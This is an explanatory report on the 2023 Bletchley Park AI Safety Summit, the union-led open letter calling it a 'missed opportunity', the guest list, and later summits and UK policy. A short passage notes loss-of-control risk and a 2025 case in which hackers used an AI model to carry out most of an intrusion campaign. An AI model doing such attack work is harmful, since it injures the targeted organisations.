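# Civil society's exclusion complaints and parallel events around the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit, and their effect on later summits

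## The Bletchley Park summit and the dispute over its subject

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on the safety of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It took place at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers, company executives, academics and some civil society groups attended, and most of the programme concerned the possible dangers of the most advanced AI models. Trade unions, rights groups and researchers objected that the government had left out the people most affected by AI, and several groups held their own events in London the same week. Further summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and Geneva is due to host another in 2027.

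### How the summit came about

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day he met President Biden at the White House. Eight days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which made public a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the warning. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited it near the top and recalled that Sunak had met the same three chief executives in Downing Street in May. Apart from Sunak, everyone quoted in the announcement worked for a technology company.

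In June the officials expected countries, technology companies and researchers to come. Their description did not include civil society, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind mentioned it in the remarks they printed. Nor did it appear in the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, the release of 24 August that gave the date and place. It entered the official description on 4 September, a few days after Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had met a group of civil society organisations. On that day the UK government also published five objectives for the summit:

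- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them
- a process by which countries could go on working together on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- subjects for joint research, including ways to test what models can do, and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

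### What "frontier AI" covered

The term "frontier AI", used in the first three objectives, decided most of what the summit would discuss. The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. In November 2023 it was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system, and its equivalents. Narrow AI, software built for one task or a few, was in scope only in the rare cases where it might have dangerous capabilities.

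The paper concentrated on the risks of misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system does not act in line with human values and intentions. Officials wrote that they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought other bodies could deal with these better. They pointed to the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima process and Britain's own white paper on AI regulation.

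The same paper, however, defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms, to individuals as well as nations. Officials thus accepted a broad meaning of safety but focused the summit on a narrow part of it. This choice had large consequences for unions and rights groups. Programs that sift job applications, set shifts or match faces for the police are usually narrow AI, and the usual complaints about them concern bias, surveillance or lost work. Both the type of system and the type of harm fell outside the summit's main business.

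### Two days of talks and what came of them

Officials had planned for about 100 participants, and roughly 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The programme, published on 16 October as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), scheduled eight roundtables for 1 November. Four were about risks: misuse, sudden leaps in what models can do, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society, which covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality. The other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. On 2 November Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan and other British ministers held talks with their foreign counterparts. The notes of those talks, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*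 (2023), deal mostly with the benefits of AI and with disinformation in the coming year's elections.

The summit had four main results. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks and promise of AI. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a state body to test new models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its remit as ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control. Ten governments and the European Union, without China, made an arrangement with ten developers, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The terms in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) consist of plans and shared aims. The Jersey Evening Post's *AI Safety Institute will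 make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says* described the arrangement as voluntary, though Sunak thought binding requirements would probably have to come. The countries also backed a report on the state of the science, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) addresses more of the 2023 objectors' concerns than its reputation suggests. The signatories noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment, health, education and justice, and posed significant risks there. They recognised a need to address human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, and called all of these issues "critically important". The word "inclusive" appears six times in the text.

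The commitments are narrower. On bias and privacy, the signatories welcomed the work of other international bodies. On frontier AI, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their own cooperation, and the agenda at the end of the text consists of building a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and developing national policies based on those risks. They used the word "inclusive" to describe economic growth, a research network and a dialogue among countries, among other things, and promised to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate". Civil society appears once, in a list of those who will need to work together. The text does not mention workers or unions, and it gives nobody outside government a right to take part in the follow-up.

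### Existential risk and present harms

The choice of subject reflected an argument that had run throughout 2023. One side put existential risk first. The Center for AI Safety gave the shortest statement of this position in May, in a sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The case for this position does not depend on extinction being likely. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared AI to pandemics, which few people worried about before COVID-19, and argued for setting up safeguards early. Sunak (2023) quoted the sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit. He called loss of control an unlikely and extreme case that people need not lose sleep over, and said that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many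 of the developers were themselves giving warnings.

The other side put present harms first. Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of doom is harmful for two reasons. Portraying AI as an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had urged readers in May to focus on current problems instead of science fiction. Earlier in the year, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, well-known critics of large language models had responded to a call for a pause in AI development signed by Elon Musk and others. They argued that the harms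 were "real and present" and came from the acts of people and corporations, and they wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Research since the summit gives little support to the claim that worry about extinction draws the general public's attention away from harms already under way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk narratives made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. Neither finding settles the matter for an institution, as the 2026 review points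 out. Although a person can worry about both, a summit has a fixed number of seats and hours. At Bletchley Park, one of the eight roundtables was mainly about harm to society, and it covered frontier models rather than the simpler software already in use in offices and police stations. This division of labour was reasonable if the other forums on the government's list were dealing well with current harms and were open to the people concerned, which the objectors doubted.

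Many people worried about both AI's current harms and the risk of extinction, and the two camps were less separate than headlines suggested. The Center for AI Safety wrote in a release that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), the AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued for discussing both. The philosopher Huw Price, who took the risk of extinction seriously, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why one should not care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, went furthest in joining the two concerns. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, she described an older man who loses his health cover to a faulty algorithm and a young father in prison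 because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether that was not existential for the man and for the father's family.

The dispute continued inside the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs' notes from the first day, records that the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. The roundtable on society, chaired by the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, used "existential" in a different sense, speaking of "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It also asked governments to involve a wide cross-section of citizens in decisions about AI. The government's official summary of both days recorded a range of views on which risks should come first, and many calls to tackle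 them together.

Someone who considers loss of control the gravest danger of the century could still object that the summit included too few of the people its decisions would affect. But critics usually combined this complaint with one about the summit's focus on speculative future risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that unions and civil society organisations widely called the event a "missed opportunity", partly because of that focus.

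### Who speaks for whom

"Civil society" means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as unions, charities, rights groups and campaigns. In London, Harris gave the usual account of their purpose, that they advocate for the public interest and hold governments and companies to account. Her next example was ten philanthropic foundations with $200 million to give, which shows how broad the term is. Official guest lists often use it even more broadly to include universities and research institutes.

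These bodies differ in whom they represent. Members of a union pay dues, elect its officers and can vote them out, so a union leader can claim to speak for a workforce. University researchers speak for their findings. A professor who studies hiring software may understand it far better than the applicants it rejects, but those applicants did not choose the professor and may want something else. A think tank is valuable for its analysis, but it answers to its trustees and funders, and it is fair to ask whether its money comes from a foundation, a government or an AI company. A rights group usually speaks for a cause and may have a large membership or none.

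Whom a host should invite depends on the purpose of the meeting. A government needs experts to find out how a model might fail, but it needs people with a mandate from those who will bear the harms when it decides which harms should come first. The participants at Bletchley Park were doing both. A list with many names under "academia and civil society" may still include nobody chosen by workers, patients or benefit claimants.

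### Timeline, June to November 2023

- **7 June:** Sunak announced the summit.
- **24 August:** The UK government named Bletchley Park as the venue and 1 and 2 November as the dates.
- **4 September:** The UK government published the five objectives.
- **11 to 25 October:** The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society each held an official preparatory event.
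- **16 October:** The UK government released the programme.
- **25 October:** The government put out a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.
- **26 October:** Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech at the Royal Society.
- **27 October:** Seven AI companies published their safety policies.
- **30 October:** The Trades Union Congress (TUC) and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group, released an open letter to Sunak. The AI Fringe, a week of public events separate from the summit, began in London.
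- **1 November:** The summit opened with the Bletchley Declaration and the eight roundtables. Harris spoke at the American embassy.
- **2 November:** Governments and companies agreed the testing arrangement, and the AI Safety Institute began work. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, named South Korea and France as the next hosts.
- **3 November:** The AI Fringe ended.

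## The open letter of 30 October 2023

More than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak two days before it opened. Three British bodies coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The signatories wanted a wider range of experts, and the communities most exposed to harm from AI, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at Bletchley Park and in the work that followed.

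### How the letter came about

The coordinators built on earlier campaigns. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* describes a parliamentary event with the TUC in June 2023, where workers told politicians about their experience of AI. It also describes a network of more than 40 organisations that campaigned against the government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which Open Rights Group also opposed. Adam Cantwell-Corn, the campaigns officer who spoke for Connected by Data on the letter, wrote in *Weeknotes* (2023) that the network was meant to turn "otherwise fragmented efforts" into a stronger political force through regular calls, away days and chat groups. Shortly before the summit, Connected by Data also held a private discussion on AI safety to help civil society groups find a common purpose.

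The unions' case had already come up in Parliament. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the TUC until the end of 2022, asked whether the summit would cover automated hiring and firing, how ministers would hear workers' views and whether they planned to invite the TUC. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied on 26 October that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights" (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He thanked the unions for their analysis and promised to keep talking to them after the summit, but he did not answer the question about an invitation.

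The coordinators released the letter before they could know exactly who was going to the summit. Connected by Data's newsletter of 27 October, *Data Policy Digest* (2023), mentions a delayed freedom of information request and much speculation about the guests. On the day of the letter, Sunak's spokesman could not give reporters an updated list, according to LBC's *Downing Street denies AI summit being snubbed by world leaders*. The signatories were therefore judging the summit by its programme, its size and what they had heard about invitations.

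### Who signed

The heading of the TUC's press release refers to "more than 100 UK and international organisations, experts and campaigners" as signatories, but its first sentence refers to more than 100 civil society organisations. The heading is safer, because individual academics and members of the House of Lords also signed, so the number of organisations is lower than the total and may be below 100.

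Unions gave the letter most of its claim to represent anyone. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* has the fullest account of them:

| Confederation | Membership |
|---|---|
| International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) | 191 million people in 167 countries and territories |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | 45 million people in 41 countries |
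| AFL-CIO, the main American federation | 12.5 million people in 60 unions |

These figures overlap, since the TUC belongs to both the ETUC and the ITUC, and the AFL-CIO belongs to the ITUC. The 191 million is a better guide to the letter's reach than any sum, though it counts all the members of organisations whose leaders signed. UNI Global, a federation of service workers' unions, also signed, as did British unions including Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists. The shopworkers' union Usdaw announced its signature in *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), describing it as a call for the workers most affected to have representation.

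The rights groups included Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International, Access Now and Big Brother Watch. Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers get the data companies keep on them, also signed. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists the Open Data Institute among the civil society signatories, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the AI Now Institute, an American research body, as voices from technology.

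Some people with inside knowledge of the government's AI work signed as individuals. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an independent committee that advised ministers, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of another official advisory board. Their signatures led to an error in British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, which named the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute as signatories. The coordinators had claimed only "individuals associated to" them. The difference matters because the Turing, Britain's national institute for AI, had hosted one of the official events leading up to the summit.

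Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the large AI companies, signed the letter late. He wrote in *The UK AI Summit* that the letter had got lost in his email and that he saw it as a "landmark moment".

### Five claims in one letter

The letter is short, and its authors ran together several complaints that need different evidence.

The signatories first argued that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". This is milder than "excluded", which Abby Burke of Open Rights Group used in the press release and Computer Weekly put in its opening line. Camrose's answer to O'Grady supports the complaint as it applies to unions. Whether the complaint holds for civil society more broadly depends on the guest list and on what one expects of it.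 Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, had warned that such voices might be shut out, but he later told PoliticsHome that the diversity of those involved had "pleasantly surprised" him.

The signatories also called the summit "a closed door event". That was true of the roundtables and most of the second day. It was less true of the preparations. The UK government held public question sessions on social media, streamed the opening speeches and promised that the findings of four partner events would feed into the planning. But members of the public who sent in questions had no part in deciding what the summit would discuss. Secrecy and exclusion are also separate problems, since ministers could have invited union leaders to private talks or broadcast a whole meeting held without them.

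The third complaint was that the agenda dwelt on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. Sunak himself had described the loss of human control as unlikely. But misuse, the summit's other main focus, did not depend on AI escaping human control. Criminals and hostile states already existed, and the only doubt was how useful the models would be to them. The letter left misuse out of its description of the agenda, which made the programme sound more fanciful than it was.

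The signatories' sharper complaint was that the same corporations that built frontier systems now sought to shape the rules. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes, for its own benefit, the rules meant to restrain it. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Marietje Schaake called for an independent process that companies could not capture. The article noted that the summit's term "frontier AI" echoed the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading developers had set up to police themselves. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the companies' readiness to accept a risk-based approach had "set off red flags" for her.

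Some people on the other side of the argument about existential risk agreed. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and had an invitation to Bletchley Park, warned that powerful technology companies were capturing the agenda. The government could reply that its new AI Safety Institute was meant to stop companies "marking their own homework". That is a fair answer on testing, but the testing was voluntary, and a company that disliked the results could leave. The presence of executives does not prove capture, but the summit produced no binding rules, so the companies had little to object to.

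The signatories' final claim was that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They therefore accepted that future risks needed managing, but disagreed with the government about where to start. They gave no argument for the claim. A plausible one is that regulators who learn to inspect a hiring program, trace responsibility for its mistakes and punish its owner acquire skills they would need for stronger systems. This argument has limits, because judging whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires secret knowledge of such weapons, which regulators would not gain from working on hiring software.

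### The harms behind the examples

The signatories wrote that small businesses and artists were losing out as a handful of big technology companies gained power. They also named four ways in which AI was harming individuals. They gave no cases of any of these harms, although there were documented cases of all four harms to individuals.

- **Dismissal by algorithm.** In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain how its software had come to dismiss drivers whom it suspected of fraud. Connected by Data reported a further ruling a few days before the letter: the city's district court had found that Uber failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. The penalty came to €584,000. Worker Info Exchange had brought the case in support of the drivers' union.
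- **Profiling for a loan.** In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a credit company that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. It had scored him on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and had not looked at his own record of paying debts. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if it continued.
- **Biometric surveillance.** South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, while he was out shopping in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. With the help of Liberty, he won his case at the Court of Appeal in 2020. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.
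- **Predictive policing.** Four weeks before the letter, the American news site The Markup published a check of 23,631 predictions that a program called Geolitica had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported, a success rate below half of one per cent.

None of these systems was a frontier model. In three of the four cases, a court or tribunal found a remedy in existing law, which gives some support to the government's view that other bodies could deal with such harms. But the remedy took about three years in Cardiff and in Finland, and the drivers and Bridges had the support of an organisation. Most people turned down by a program have no such help, and many never learn that a program was involved.

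On the first day of the summit, Amnesty International UK made a separate criticism about the use of AI in welfare. A week earlier, Sunak had backed AI tools to "clamp down" on benefit fraudsters. Damini Satija, who led Amnesty's work on algorithms, replied that he had neglected research on how such systems discriminate. She cited an earlier British trial in which the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations. She also cited the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting false child benefit claims, whose racial bias Amnesty had documented in 2021. The scandal over those benefits had brought down the Dutch government in January of that year. Satija added that states often present such systems as technical fixes when their real purpose is to cut costs. Her complaint was more specific than the letter's because it concerned a use of AI that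 the prime minister was then promoting.

### The case for a narrow summit

The best defence of the government's choice came a week after the summit, when Matt Clifford and Emran Mian gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Clifford, a technology investor, had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Mian was a senior official in the technology department. The transcript is titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

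Clifford first argued that governments had to step in quickly. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost between ten and a hundred times as much. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 at a time when it had no serious rival. With competitors close behind, each extra month of testing would cost a company money. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks needed to test for the worst misuse.

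A narrow subject also made agreement easier. The United States and China both signed the summit's text on AI risk, at a time when they agreed on little else in technology. Even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand. Clifford listed the breadth of "safety" among the unanswered questions, and predicted "fierce international debate" over whether it should include bias and unequal economic effects. If the government had tried to settle all this at a first meeting of two days, it might have reached no agreement. Camrose had made a similar point about the number of guests in UKTN (2023). He would have liked more than Bletchley Park could hold, but said the limit had brought "real focus and discipline".

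Officials had also argued before the summit that it should focus on the safety of the most advanced models, because several forums already covered present harms but no international meeting had made this its main subject. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, acknowledged the criticism of the narrow guest list but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

Clifford and Mian also denied ignoring present harms. Mian called the division between groups that cared about current risks and companies that cared about existential ones "massively oversold". Clifford described a demonstration from the first day in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a person whose words suggested a working-class background.

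Much of this is persuasive, especially on timing, but the division of labour is the weakest part. Africanews' *Artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that on the day of the letter the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing the most advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, which the British government had listed among the forums already working on other risks. Frontier AI therefore had another forum, although China was not in it. The domestic half of the argument also had a gap. In a Commons debate on 9 November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, recalled that ministers had expected to legislate to require regulators to take account of the principles in their AI white paper. The government's programme for the new session contained no such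 bill.

A narrow subject does not determine who is invited either. The government could have invited a union leader to the roundtable on frontier AI and society without changing its agenda.

### How the two warnings have fared

By late 2026 it had become hard to call frontier risks remote. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, published by Parallel Parliament as *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra cited findings of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The institute had reported that models' capabilities had risen sharply over the previous 18 months and that further growth was "almost certain". It was also tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations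 and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

The harms described in the letter persisted. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on the Department for Work and Pensions' internal assessment of a program that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Officials had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in the people it picked out for investigation, which was close to what Satija had warned about. A year later, the Home Office released test results for the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database of photographs. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people.

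The other forums that the government had relied on did produce rules. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based only on a profile, and has restricted live facial recognition by police. These rules do not apply in Britain. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024, but its general principles offer little immediate help to someone whose benefit claim has been rejected. The signatories were right that present harms needed more attention, but they were mistaken in suggesting that the summit's own subject could wait.

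### Coverage and the government's answer

The press covered the letter widely. The Financial Times reported it first, as an exclusive. The coordinators' log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 49 entries from 30 October to 6 November: 39 online, two news agencies and eight broadcasts, including the BBC's main evening television news. Connected by Data later wrote of "over 50 media hits within a week".

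The number of independent reports was smaller. ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and an industrial trade magazine carried the same story under nearly the same headline, and the Economic Times of India, Africanews and TRT World shared another. One Guardian article in the log has a web address dated 16 November, outside the week. The Scientific American article in the log is mainly about a different text, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), a statement by groups that had attended the summit. Even so, news agency copy brought the letter's main sentence to readers far from London. Africanews quoted the line about marginalised communities and workers in a general report on the summit's opening.

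The coordinators' account of the campaign mentions no direct reply from Sunak. Michelle Donelan did not mention the letter when she reported to the Commons on 9 November. She told a Labour MP who asked about the creative industries that not everybody could attend a two-day meeting on frontier AI. At the committee hearing the day before, the Labour MP Dawn Butler had told officials that some organisations felt left out. Mian replied that some of the reporting was "probably slightly overdone", but he did not name the letter or its signatories.

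Connected by Data nevertheless claimed in its annual report that the letter had lent weight to the civil society groups inside the summit and had forced politicians to address the role of workers. The first claim is plausible, though the report gives no evidence for it. Connected by Data's newsletter of 16 November, *Data Policy Digest* (2023), pointed to Kamala Harris's speech in London and to Politico's remark that it echoed the concerns of civil society groups. That similarity does not establish influence, and the American government had its own reasons for caring about bias and civil rights. A later campaign, an open letter about public education on AI, got a more ordinary response. Ministers replied in writing in 2025, and Connected by Data's *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025) includes their assurance that officials would arrange a meeting.

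### The unions' demands in law

The open letter calls for seats and influence. It does not demand legislation or specify how many seats, for whom or with what powers. This made it easy for a hundred signatories with different aims to agree, and for ministers to say they were already listening.

The TUC published its legal demands separately in April 2024, as the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. Employment barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted it with help from an advisory group that included Connected by Data. The bill concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. Its strictest provisions apply to "high-risk" decisions, those with legal or similarly serious effects on a worker or job applicant.

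Under the TUC's bill, an employer in Britain would have to assess the risks and consult the workforce or its union before using AI for such decisions. Anyone affected would have a right to a personal explanation, which the two Uber drivers had to go through two courts to seek, and could ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The bill would ban software that claims to read emotions where its use would harm workers, and would make it easier to prove discrimination by an algorithm. It would also give unions access to data that employers hold on their members.

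The bill has not become law. Labour came to power in July 2024, and its main employment reform, the Employment Rights Act, passed in December 2025 without the TUC's scheme for AI. The Conservatives' data bill, which the coordinators had opposed, would have relaxed the limits on significant decisions made without human involvement. It lapsed at the 2024 election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 relaxed those limits too. People keep the right to know about such a decision, challenge it and have a person review it. In January 2026 a speaker in a parliamentary debate reported by Westminster Brief still described how the government would eventually regulate AI as an open question, and at the end of that year Britain had no general AI law.

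The unions had a more modest success in Wales. The Wales TUC and Connected by Data published a joint report on how workers understood AI. According to Ceri Williams of the Wales TUC, the report led to a government committee that was to introduce guidance on the use of AI for key workers in the public sector.

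## Who was invited, and what the invited groups said

The UK government invited civil society groups to Bletchley Park but left out organised labour. It published its list of confirmed guests on 31 October 2023, the day after the open letter and the day before the summit opened. The list includes 46 organisations under "academia and civil society", compared with 40 companies and related bodies. None of its 120 entries is a trade union.

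### The guest list

The other entries are 40 companies and related bodies, 27 governments (not counting Britain, the host), and 7 multilateral organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD. Of the 40 industry guests, 34 were technology companies and half had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. By number of organisations, at least, big tech firms did not dominate the summit, contrary to Computer Weekly's earlier summary of the letter's complaint as "a closed shop dominated by big tech firms".

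Six of the industry guests were not technology companies, and one of these was techUK, a trade association. It speaks for technology firms much as the TUC speaks for unions, so by inviting it the government accepted that a membership body could usefully attend a summit on frontier AI. There is a similar gap among the multilateral organisations. The list includes the UN agencies for telecommunications and for education and culture, but not the International Labour Organization, where unions vote alongside governments and employers.

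The 46 are a mixed group. Sorted by what they mainly do, they fall out roughly as follows:

| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their schools and centres | 17 | Stanford, University of Birmingham, National University of Singapore |
| Research institutes, academies and think tanks | 14 | Alan Turing Institute, Royal Society, RAND Corporation |
| Rights and advocacy bodies | 7 | Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
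| AI safety groups | 6 | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Funders | 2 | Open Philanthropy, Advanced Research and Invention Agency |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The AI Now Institute does research but is counted among the seven advocacy bodies because it campaigns for regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies how AI affects people, is counted as a research institute but could also have been counted as an advocacy body. Two more organisations that work on AI safety, Apollo Research and Conjecture, are counted as companies. No reasonable sorting changes the main result that about two-thirds of the 46 are research organisations.

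The number of separate institutions is also lower than 46. Oxford University has three entries, including its Internet Institute and Blavatnik School of Government, and Stanford has two. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, which is on the industry list.

Several of the 46 are not civil society in the strict sense. African states set up the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, one of the seven in the advocacy row. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British public agency, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Matt Clifford was its chair. Sunak's other representative for the summit, Jonathan Black, was on leave from the civil service as a fellow of the Blavatnik School. Neither connection is improper, but the heading suggests that these guests were further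 from the British state than they were.

The group was also geographically narrow, as at least 34 of the 46 are British or American. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes one guest, Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, who was based in Bangalore. If the conversation was truly global, she asked, "why is it mostly U.S. and U.K. civil society"? The governments were more varied and included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda.

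Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Access Now, Article 19 and Big Brother Watch had all signed the open letter, but none of them is on the list of invited organisations. The list also includes no organisation of patients, benefit claimants, consumers or disabled people. The government invited people who study how AI affects these groups, and some who campaign about those effects, but hardly anyone the groups had chosen to represent them.

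### How the government chose its guests

The UK government limited the summit to around 100 participants, explaining in its introduction to the summit that "a small and focused discussion" was necessary to meet the objectives. It said it would invite countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies "who have already done thinking in this area". Because the summit was about frontier AI, this criterion favoured university researchers and AI safety groups over unions whose long experience was with software that sets shifts or dismisses drivers.

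In a series of posts on X, Clifford said he expected about 100 people, "roughly split" between cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and representatives of international civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported that he attributed the limit to the small venue and the need for focus, and spoke of "very tough decisions about invitations". Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but he said that only companies building the most powerful models would get a place.

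This last rule drew complaints from business. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that leaving out prominent start-ups risked decisions being made without input from the people closest to the work. Clifford had anticipated the suspicion that large companies would use the summit to "pull up the drawbridge" by winning rules that only they could afford to follow. He argued that the purpose was the opposite, and that companies with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny while those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

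Ryan Carrier, who ran the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that concentrating on frontier developers assumed governments and corporations already knew enough to recognise the harms. He said people affected by AI would be "voiceless", and harms that only they could see would go unaddressed. This is a stronger argument for wider participation than fairness alone, because it gives a government that cares only about good decisions a reason to invite those people.

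The final list did not follow Clifford's plan closely. The company guests included Sony, the defence firm Helsing and the security consultancy Trail of Bits, none of which was building the most powerful models. Officials had relaxed the frontier rule for companies, which made it harder to justify leaving out unions by citing the summit's narrow subject. Civil society seems to have received less than the quarter of places that Clifford had suggested. The safety groups, the independent policy institutes, Open Philanthropy and the advocacy bodies other than the African Commission make up about 18 of the 120 entries, or 15 per cent. The comparison is loose because Clifford was talking about people and the list is of organisations.

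The public could not check any of this for most of October. The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, asked the technology department several times who was attending. Officials replied that they did not confirm attendees so far ahead, which was "entirely normal for summits of this nature", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. Abigail Burke of Open Rights Group objected to the lack of a public list and to the companies' presence. She argued that firms that profit from AI have an interest in moving the discussion from current harms to theoretical future ones.

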